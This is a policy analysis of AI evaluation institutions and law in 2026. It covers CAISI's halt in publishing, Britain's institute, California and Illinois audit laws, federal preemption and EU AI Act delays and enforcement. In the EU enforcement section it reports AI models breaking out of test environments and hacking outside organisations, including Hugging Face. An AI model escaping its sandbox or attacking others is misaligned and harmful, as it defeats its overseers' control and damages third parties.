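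The same report lists American models' scores on the browser tasks, including 57% for Mythos Preview, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2. So even in July the institute could publish figures on an American model's offensive skills, at least as a comparison in a report about a Chinese model. That exception fits the Action Plan, which directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models and contained no such instruction for American ones.

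On June 26, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, objected to the halt. Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, asking them to let CAISI publish its research where possible. Budd supported the effort to secure government systems and wanted the NSA and CAISI to work together. He argued that open findings help later researchers, including the private groups that leading developers hire to test their models. He also cited the DeepSeek reports, which had warned American businesses about security flaws in models they might otherwise adopt.

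CAISI had already found a way to publish results without revealing its tests: its DeepSeek V4 report gave the PortBench scores but withheld the tasks. This dealt with two reasonable concerns about publication, that a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network could help attackers and that developers may train on test questions that become public. A score tells an attacker very little. Publishing nothing harms outside evaluators much more, because they can no longer compare their own results with the government's or learn which methods its testers found useful.

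The pause has also continued after its stated reason ended. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that officials finalised the voluntary testing framework in August but that the White House has not released it. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In November the Associated Press still described CAISI as having stopped publishing. Researchers who want to build a test for this framework can't find out what threshold the government uses.

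Early evidence on how officials would use test results was also discouraging. On June 12 the Commerce Department's export-control bureau ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Brennan Center writes that the bureau apparently acted because another company had warned of a loophole in the models' safeguards. The new testing process was not yet running, so it could not have informed the decision.

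Research through partners continued, and some of it was published. On October 28, 2026, Scale AI released DualChem, the first benchmark from a joint research agreement it had announced with the institute in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes 600 expert-written chemistry questions that could serve a good or bad purpose, such as how to carry out a synthesis. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on them. The models answered about half correctly, and the best model got about 67% right. Scale's researchers expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. Models that recognised a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it anyway.

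The agreement behind DualChem began under the AI Safety Institute and survived both changes of name. Its focus on chemistry probably helped, because the government chose that subject when Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and chemical weapons are on Lutnick's list. Scale also had its own staff and a business selling evaluation tools, so it could finish and publish the work even though CAISI had stopped publishing its own reports. A university group that depended on the institute to release a joint result would have been much worse off.

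### The new name and the White House

By the time DualChem appeared, the institute had been renamed a second time, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name followed from a government-wide change in terminology and had little to do with the institute's work. On September 29, 2026, the day companies signed the voluntary White House Accord, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which made "Super Intelligence" the government's term for AI in general. NASA began updating its communications to match, including the explainer by Friesen (2024), now titled *What is Super Intelligence?*

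The change in who directs the staff matters more. On October 12 Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the institute. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they agree with each other, and Budd had already addressed his June letter to Kratsios and Cairncross.

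Critics fear that the White House could soften or bury findings that embarrass the technology industry. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses a definition of accountability with three conditions: others can observe what a body does, a competent forum can make it explain itself, and that forum can impose consequences. Without public reports, outsiders cannot observe CAISI's findings, and informal reporting lines may leave Congress unsure whom to question about them.

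The institute never had much formal independence, however. It is an office inside a department whose secretary rewrote its tasks in a single announcement, and no statute protects it, although members of Congress have proposed one. It did have some distance from politicians, because NIST's scientists ran the tests and published the methods, and politicians commented afterwards, as Lutnick did in 2025. If the people who make AI policy also supervise the testers, they can influence a finding before anyone else has seen it. Nobody has produced an example of an altered result, though a halt in publication would make one very hard to detect.

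Supporters of the arrangement think, plausibly, that being close to the president could bring the institute prominence and perhaps more money. A persuasive test result shown to Kratsios or Cairncross might affect policy within days, whereas a report on NIST's website might have no effect. Attention from senior officials could also settle the overlap between CAISSI and the agencies named in Executive Order 14409. The institute may have become more useful to the White House, but by November there was little sign that it had become stronger. The Associated Press was still reporting a $10 million allocation and no permanent director.

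The two possibilities have similar short-run effects on outside researchers. Even if CAISI gains influence, few officials use its work, and what they want to know may be secret.

### Britain's institute kept its money

Britain's institute also got a new name and a narrower remit but did not decline, so those changes alone do not explain the weakening of the US institute. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, almost four months before Lutnick's announcement and days after a summit in Paris where US Vice President JD Vance had called for less regulation of AI. Britain was more explicit than the United States about what it was dropping. Meyer reported that the institute would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and AI-driven disinformation. It gained a team on criminal misuse, which works with the interior ministry.

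Funding is the main difference between the two institutes. The Associated Press report put the American institute's allocation at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of around $80 million a year. The British institute's own figure is £66 million. The institute inherited this level of funding from a government taskforce that received £100 million in 2023. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100 the following year.

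The British institute also funds outside research, which the American institute could hardly afford on $10 million a year. Before the renaming, the government had announced £8.5 million in grants for research on protecting society from AI risks. In July 2025, after the renaming, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI systems from acting in ways that people did not intend. Each project could receive up to £1 million. Canada's institute, several companies and some charities contributed, so British public money covered only part of it. The fund was worth about $20 million, twice the American institute's annual budget.

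The British institute began its largest grant programme five months after removing "safety" from its name, and the programme funds research on alignment, the most traditional safety topic. Researchers who took the renaming to mean that British safety research was ending, and planned accordingly, would have missed the best public funding in the field.

The British institute's larger budget did not help researchers whose topics the government had dropped. Despite the extra £50 million or so a year, a researcher who tests models for racial bias lost the institute as a likely user in Britain, just as in the United States. Someone with a good test of chemical risks could find a user even at the much poorer American institute. The institutes could still use only researchers whose work fell within their remits, and their budgets limited how many of those researchers they could employ, support or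 pay.

The British institute became more open after its renaming, publishing its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025 and its results on Mythos Preview the following April. The American institute stopped publishing in the summer of 2026, even though it had kept the same name for a year and its budget had not changed. The halt came from a dispute over who in the administration should control the testing of dangerous models.

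The institutes' international network also changed its name. Its founding members were nine countries and the EU, and it first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. In December 2025 the members dropped "AI Safety Institutes" from the name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes their earlier joint work fairly well, which included trial runs of the same tests in several countries to see whether the results agreed.

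Two cases are too few to establish why Britain paid for this work and the United States didn't. Britain made its large commitment early, and the same party has governed since July 2024, before the institute was renamed. The American institute never received the money its founders wanted, so Trump's officials had no large budget to cut. The British institute has no more legal protection than the American one, since it is part of a government department and a minister could shrink it without Parliament repealing a law.

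## California's veto and the return of outside audits in state law

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have given evaluators statutory protection that neither institute had. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, including its requirement to hire outside auditors, on September 29. Illinois has since enacted its own audit requirement, but it takes effect two years later than California's would have and gives auditors less to assess.

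### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) adopted the 2023 federal order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but covered a model only if its training also cost more than $100 million. It also covered companies that spent more than $10 million to fine-tune (train further) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. Starting in 2027, a state agency would have set the computing thresholds.

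The bill was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed it. The protocol would have had to include a procedure for testing whether the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harms, even after modifications such as the removal of its safeguards.

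Before releasing a model, the developer would also have had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, and to record the tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the procedure. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. These duties would have created work for people who design tests and people who can replicate them, although under the bill only auditors and, for some documents, the state attorney general would have had access to the unredacted material.

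Starting January 1, 2026, every covered developer would have had to hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it was meeting these duties. The developer would have published a redacted version of the report, and the attorney general could have asked for the full one. The state would have had until January 1, 2027, to issue binding rules for audits, so auditors might have finished their first audits before the rules existed.

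Those rules had to be consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. California's audits would therefore have depended partly on a federal institute whose tasks Lutnick rewrote seven months before the first audits were due. A state law would have protected the demand for audits, but federal officials could still have influenced their content.

Under the bill, a developer's first violation could have brought a fine of up to 10% of what it spent on computing power to train the model, or $10 million for a $100 million training run. But the fines would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that skipped its audit without causing either would mainly have risked a court order.

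### Newsom's reasons and the replies

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He argued that it covered only the largest and most expensive ones, although smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and so could give the public a false sense of security. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model.

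Newsom agreed with the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and he accepted that the state might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He wanted that law to rest on empirical evidence. He cited the US AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of how officials were gathering it, but did not mention the audits.

The blogger thezvi replied in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill mostly asked developers to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. This is a fair description of the required safety protocol, but it understates the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. In Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024), one of the bill's co-sponsors said that Newsom had given up the country's most promising opportunity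 to put guardrails on AI. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation, though it called efforts to promote AI safety critical and expected work on new standards in 2025.

Newsom's later decisions cast doubt on his stated objection about size. A year after the veto, he signed another bill by Wiener, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it does even less about small, specialised models than SB 1047 would have. His complaint about strict standards is more consistent with signing SB 53, which mostly requires companies to disclose what they do.

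### How the audit duty came back

Less than five months after the veto, Illinois state representative Daniel Didech introduced a bill with a similar audit requirement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act* (2025) would have made developers publish a "safety and security protocol" (SB 1047's term) and hire an auditor every year to report on whether they had followed it.

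California's SB 53 drew on an expert report that Newsom had asked for, according to the California Governor's Office (2025). An earlier version of the bill included outside audits, but legislators removed them before passage. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as enacted, doesn't require them either. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with rules that generally require developers to assess and disclose how they manage risks.

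Illinois made the audit a legal requirement in 2026 through Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Didech led in the state House. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

| Law | Who must comply with the main duties | What someone checks | Who checks it | From when |
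|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost, and some companies that fine-tune them | Testing, safeguards, the safety protocol and reasonable care | Independent auditor, every year | January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million | Published safety framework and incident reports | State officials; no outside auditor | January 2026 |
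| New York RAISE Act | As in SB 53, but only for models with more than $100 million in computing costs | Published safety framework and incident reports | State officials; no outside auditor | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | The developer's own framework, its public reports and its internal controls | Independent auditor, every year | January 1, 2028 |

The Illinois audits start exactly two years after SB 1047's would have, so each developer will have two fewer annual audits. For Google, Anthropic and OpenAI alone, that is a total of six fewer audits.

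The wait for useful findings could be closer to three years. Under SB 1047, developers would probably have needed a protocol from January 2025, so the first auditors could have reviewed a year of records. Illinois requires developers to have a framework and hire an auditor starting on the same day, so nobody can check a full year of compliance until 2029. Developers will at least have older records, because SB 53 already requires them to publish frameworks.

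The two-year figure is correct only if California would have kept to its schedule. A 2024 California State Assembly analysis lists a proposed amendment that would have started the audits in 2028, the same year as in Illinois. A lawsuit or a later amendment could also have delayed them.

Illinois's duty should reach most large American developers, since it applies to companies that deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws together set a national standard in practice, because developers offer the same systems nationwide.

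### What a compliance audit asks of researchers

Auditing a company's promises is different from testing its model. A developer might promise in its framework to test every new model for skill with pathogens before release, and to add stronger safeguards if the model exceeds a certain score.

A researcher evaluating the model would write or choose the questions, get access to the model, try hard to bring out its best performance and report the score. The auditor would start with a list of the models the company released that year. For each one, the auditor would look for a record of the test, check that it took place before release and on the version customers received, and compare the score with the threshold. If the score was too high, the auditor would look for evidence that staff had switched on the promised safeguards. Finally, the auditor would compare these findings with what the company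 had told the public.

Much of the audit process in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles financial auditing. Audits must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The report must describe the method, any material failures to comply and the developer's internal controls, and the lead auditor must sign it. Developers may require auditors to work on their premises and may restrict note-taking and copying, which will be awkward for academics used to publishing their data.

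An auditor must have experience employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. An accounting firm could meet that condition by hiring evaluators as contractors, so a small research group may be more likely to work for an auditor than to become one. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The act allows payment for the audit but doesn't specify whether a group that already earns money by testing a developer's models is independent enough to audit that developer.

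Auditors still need skill in evaluation, because one who can't tell a good test from a bad one will struggle to judge whether a company has carried out its framework. But the act gives auditors access to "materials" without specifically mentioning the models, so they may have to argue for permission to rerun a test. SB 1047's requirement for replicable records would have made rerunning tests much easier.

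A company with weak promises can also pass an audit. If its framework sets the danger threshold very high, the auditor may find full compliance and learn little about the risk. Under SB 1047, auditors would have checked, among other duties, whether the company took reasonable care and avoided releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. That would have been hard to do without some view of how dangerous the model was.

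Outside tests can still enter the Illinois system through developers' frameworks, which must describe how they incorporate national and international standards and best practices, and how developers use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If a test of biological risk became accepted practice, a developer might write it into its framework, and the auditor would then check that the developer had run it. This route is slower and less certain than having a regulator choose the test.

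California's newest law on the subject, SB 813, which Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, is closer to model evaluation, but it's voluntary. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set terms by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Applicants must list the benchmarks and methods they plan to use, which gives evaluation researchers an obvious group of users. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, but some might for legal protection, since a court hearing a claim that an AI system caused harm may consider an audit that met the state's standards.

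Newsom also signed a law creating a state registry of AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. He had earlier vetoed compulsory audits, and developers are still free not to use the auditors.

### Whether the veto destroyed the demand or delayed it

Later state laws have restored only part of what evaluators lost when SB 1047 was vetoed. They do not appear to revive its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, or its rule that outsiders must be able to replicate a developer's tests. Illinois's SB 315 also covers fewer companies. It excludes, for example, a developer with a $200 million training run and little revenue, which SB 1047 would have covered. The Illinois attorney general is entitled only to a redacted audit report, while California's could have demanded the full text under SB 1047.

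Illinois is stricter about the audit itself. Levi and colleagues note that a developer that doesn't get one faces a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. But $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be required to have an audit, so the penalty alone may not persuade a reluctant developer.

There is also good evidence that the veto only delayed the audits and that laws with wider support followed. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes state lawmakers who dropped broad bills after vetoes and later proposed narrower ones. Nobody in the Illinois House voted against SB 315, and its sponsors included Republicans. Wide support makes repeal less likely, which matters to a research group deciding whether to train auditors for work that begins in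 2028.

It is much less clear that the veto caused this support. Models became far more capable between 2024 and 2026, particularly at hacking, and that alone could have changed votes. The Associated Press also presents the Illinois vote as a response to the lack of federal rules. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, other states might have copied it, as New York and Illinois borrowed from SB 53.

The delay account therefore explains the audits fairly well, but not what happened to the tougher duties around them. Auditors who specialise in checking records lost two years of compulsory work, while researchers who hoped the law would require replicable tests of dangerous capabilities still have no such requirement.

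Nobody appears to have documented an evaluator that cancelled a hire, a grant or a test because of the veto. Groups rarely announce the plans they drop, so this is weak evidence that none did. But few had probably made large commitments, because only a month passed between the final vote and the veto, Newsom's signature was never certain, and the bill gave California until 2027 to publish its audit rules. Research on auditing also continued, including the 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues. A group that kept its audit staff may not have to wait for Illinois, because the companies in the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026.

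### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one begins. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republican lawmakers were again circulating language in November 2025 to stop states from enforcing their AI laws. In December Trump signed an executive order against state laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". A president can't repeal a state law, so he told the attorney general to set up a task force that would challenge such laws in court, and he threatened to withhold federal grants from states that had them.

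Six months later, the Associated Press found no sign that the administration had sued a state over its AI law or withheld any money. In July 2026 the administration put forward a proposal aimed at state AI laws on ideological grounds. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal centred on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed. Illinois's act deals with catastrophic risks, so it seems a less natural target for an ideological complaint.

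The proposals in Congress are a greater threat to the state audits, but some of them would create more demand for auditors. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The ban would apply to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, which probably includes Illinois's audit law. If Congress passed such a ban in early 2027, it would last until early 2030 and block the first two years of Illinois audits.

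The same draft would require audits twice a year at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The four developers would undergo eight audits a year in total, compared with four under the Illinois law.

Members of both parties strongly criticized the draft. On July 23, Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, which also includes independent audits. Trahan was among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules.

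Illinois legislators had prepared for a federal law of this kind. Their act lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule requires independent audits about as strict as the state's. This keeps a weaker federal guideline from replacing the audits, but it would not protect them if Congress overrode the whole act.

In September, Republican Senate majority leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating another bill that would override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the bill would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of unsafe ones. Later that month, 26 attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI quickly but preserve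 the states' ability to oversee the industry, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026. In September, the senators had not settled who would run the safety tests, a question that matters a lot to auditors. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If Congress gave that job to federal staff and overrode the state laws without requiring private audits, independent auditors would lose the only compulsory work that any American law has so far provided for.

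## Postponed and withdrawn rules in the European Union

While American auditors wait for state laws to take effect, European evaluators already had a law in force, the EU's AI Act. Its duties were to start in stages between February 2025 and August 2027. Legislators have since postponed a large share of them, but not the rules for the most capable models. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and enforces some of them, has also withdrawn a proposed companion law on liability.

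After a repeal, evaluators should look for other users of their work straight away. They can reasonably wait for a postponed duty because it stays in the law, but those who prepared for the old date have to pay for the wait themselves.

### Two sources of demand in the AI Act

The Act creates demand for testing partly through its rules on high-risk AI systems. These include systems for certain uses in employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, listed in Annex III, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices, which are covered by the product laws listed in Annex I. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, robustness and bias.

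The other part covers general-purpose AI models, which people can use for many tasks. The most capable models are subject to extra requirements, including evaluation, because they may pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the timetable for the rules on high-risk AI systems but not for those on general-purpose models.

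| Rules | Original start | Current start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in Annex I products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2, 2026 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

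The delay is therefore 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for products. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that legislators did not roll back anything already in force. The Omnibus took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

### The missing standards and the critics' reply

Legislators said they delayed the rules because technical standards were late, as were the national authorities meant to supervise the rules. The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it requires suitable accuracy but does not set an acceptable error rate for a system that ranks job applicants. Harmonised standards, written by European standards bodies, are supposed to supply that detail. If a provider follows one that the EU has officially published, authorities presume that its system meets the corresponding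 requirement. Without standards, each provider has to interpret the requirements itself, and the authorities may disagree with its interpretation.

The shortage of capable authorities was also expected. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* reported a warning from Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who had helped draft the Act, that most member states were "almost broke" and were losing technical experts to better-paid jobs in technology companies.

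Critics replied that the EU was making the public bear the consequences of the institutions' own lateness. Clearer standards in 2028 would not help a person whom a biased hiring system rejected in 2027. More than 120 civil society groups opposed the wider package of changes to EU digital law in November 2025, calling it a major rollback of fundamental rights. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities also expressed concern about postponing the core high-risk rules and asked legislators to keep the delay as short as possible.

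The original proposal answered part of this criticism. According to Agent Liability EU's *Digital Omnibus AI Act delay explained*, the Commission proposed December 2027 as the latest date for the Annex III rules, which could have started earlier if the Commission decided that adequate compliance tools were ready. Legislators instead chose a fixed date, which is easier for companies to plan around, but the duties will not apply until December 2027 even if every standard is finished well before then. Missing standards are therefore a good explanation for some delay, but a weaker one for its exact length.

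The critics' best argument concerns a less noticed provision, which exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start, unless the provider later makes a significant change to the design. According to the preamble to the European Union's regulation, selling a single unit before the deadline is enough to exempt later units of the same model. The Act had such an exemption from the beginning, but moving the start date gave companies longer to qualify. A hiring system launched in March 2027 would have needed a conformity assessment under the old timetable but might never need one under the new timetable.

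Some of the demand is therefore permanently lost. How much depends on how often providers redesign their systems, and AI products tend to change quickly. But providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, however old the system is.

### What the delay means for developers of conformity tests

A company that hired test developers to be ready for August 2026 had to pay their salaries for 16 more months before its customers faced any duty. The Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, but the old date remained the law until late July 2026, so a cautious company had to keep preparing for it.

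The wait may prevent wasted work for some of these developers. An accuracy test built before the standard exists may use the wrong measure or the wrong kind of data, and its developer would then have to rebuild it. Research that doesn't depend on the wording of a standard, such as a new method for finding bias in training data, benefits much less from the delay.

Publicly funded work on compliance tests also began well before the duties take effect. DevelopmentAid lists an EU call, with bids due in May 2024, for a pilot of "Union Testing Facilities" that would help national authorities check AI systems already on the market. The winner was to deliver validated test procedures and tools, and training material for the authorities. Under the new timetable, officials will not be able to use those tools to check compliance with the Annex III duties until three and a half years after the bids were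 due.

Outside testers would not have received most of the Annex III work even without the postponement. Among Annex III systems, the Omnibus lists categories of outside assessors only for biometric ones, such as facial recognition and emotion recognition. Providers of the other systems generally assess their own products, so a developer of tests for hiring software would have to sell the tests to the software's provider.

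Outside assessors have a larger role in assessing AI in products. Under certain conditions, bodies that already check products such as medical devices may assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months from July 27, 2026. That period ends in January 2028, six months before the duties for such products begin, so a body that wants to carry out the compulsory assessments will need approval under the AI Act itself.

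The content of the tests may change too. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must identify requirements that it can relax because another product law already protects people equally well. Legislators also moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, so someone designing a test for an industrial robot now has to follow machinery law instead. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into that law by August 2028.

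The Omnibus also created some new demand for safety research. Its ban on systems that produce sexual images without consent covers a general image generator if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Safeguards count as adequate if they demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, even when users try foreseeable ways around them. A provider would struggle to demonstrate that without red-teaming. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, a year before the postponed Annex III rules.

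Legislators also helped researchers who study bias by making some tests easier to run. Since July 2026, developers and users of AI systems have been able to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and they follow strict safeguards. Previously, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to do this. The change does not require anyone to run bias tests.

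### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people sue when an AI system harmed them. Victims ordinarily have to prove that someone was at fault and that the fault caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a company's software. Under the proposal, a court could have ordered a company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system suspected of causing the harm. If the company refused, the court could have presumed that it had breached its duty of care. In some cases the court could also have presumed that the breach had caused the system's harmful output.

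The directive would have given companies a reason to buy tests, even though it would not have required them. A developer could have used good test records to rebut a presumption against it. Claimants would have needed experts to read those records, and insurers might have asked for evaluations before setting a premium. These effects are plausible, but nobody can measure the demand they would have created, because the directive never became law.

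In February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between Parliament and the member states, and it formally withdrew the proposal that October. Like Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the withdrawal removed no existing duty. But there had been much less reason to expect the EU proposal to become law, because it had been stuck for more than two years. An evaluator who had hired staff in anticipation of it would have been taking a very large risk.

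The postponement of the high-risk rules would also have weakened the directive. Its presumptions relied heavily on the duties of care in the AI Act, and most of those duties will not apply to high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

A revised Product Liability Directive replaces some of the demand for testing that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive might have created. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, explicitly covers software, and lets courts order disclosure of evidence and presume that a product was defective. But it covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A person wrongly refused a job by a biased system would have had a better chance of compensation under the withdrawn directive. Tests for discrimination therefore lost more potential demand than tests for physical safety.

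### Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as planned. Its AI Office can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself, require the developer to reduce a risk, and restrict access to the European market. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that a developer can be fined just for refusing an information request, wherever it is headquartered.

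Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €300 million for a developer with €10 billion in revenue. The maximum fine for a repeat violation of the Illinois audit law is $3 million. A developer therefore has a much stronger financial reason to be able to show the AI Office a credible evaluation.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office more AI systems to supervise. The office now has exclusive responsibility, with some exceptions, for systems that a company builds on a general-purpose model from its own corporate group, such as a chatbot that runs on its developer's model. It also supervises AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, the European Union's regulation lets the office inspect premises, order access to the system and appoint independent experts and auditors. Such appointments could bring outside evaluators paid work when the office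 lacks the skills for an investigation.

The Commission began by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported in August. The requests came after AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

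In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said that requests to OpenAI and Anthropic covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Asking about external evaluation does not oblige a developer to commission any, but a developer that has to describe its outside testing to a regulator will find it embarrassing to have none.

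According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission could open formal investigations that month, although the decision might slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The AI Act's exemption for research is the main legal obstacle. Both incidents happened during testing, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act covers them, as *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) also reported. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research.

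This dispute directly affects evaluators because it is about evaluation itself. If the Commission's interpretation prevails, developers will have to show that their tests are safe to run, and they may need outside help to check that a test environment is sealed. If the lawyers who favour a broad research exemption are right, some of the most dangerous testing will take place before the EU's rules apply.

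### The AI Office's €9.08 million tender

The AI Office also buys evaluation work directly. In spring 2025 it announced a tender worth €9.08 million to help it monitor compliance and assess the risks of general-purpose models. The formal call followed in July, with bids due on August 25 and funding from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025). The Commission divided the work into six contracts. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety researchers to bid, lists their amounts.

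| Lot | Amount | Selected contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2. Cyberattacks | €2 million | Not identified |
| 3. Loss of control over AI systems | €1.8 million | Not identified |
| 4. Harmful manipulation of people | €1.2 million | Lead not identified; FAR.AI is a subcontractor |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks, such as bias and threats to free speech | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group and partners |
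| 6. Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Not identified |

These are the amounts first announced. *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), licitatia.ro's Romanian listing of the July call, gives a slightly higher estimate of €9.33 million for the whole tender. The final contract prices may differ from both.

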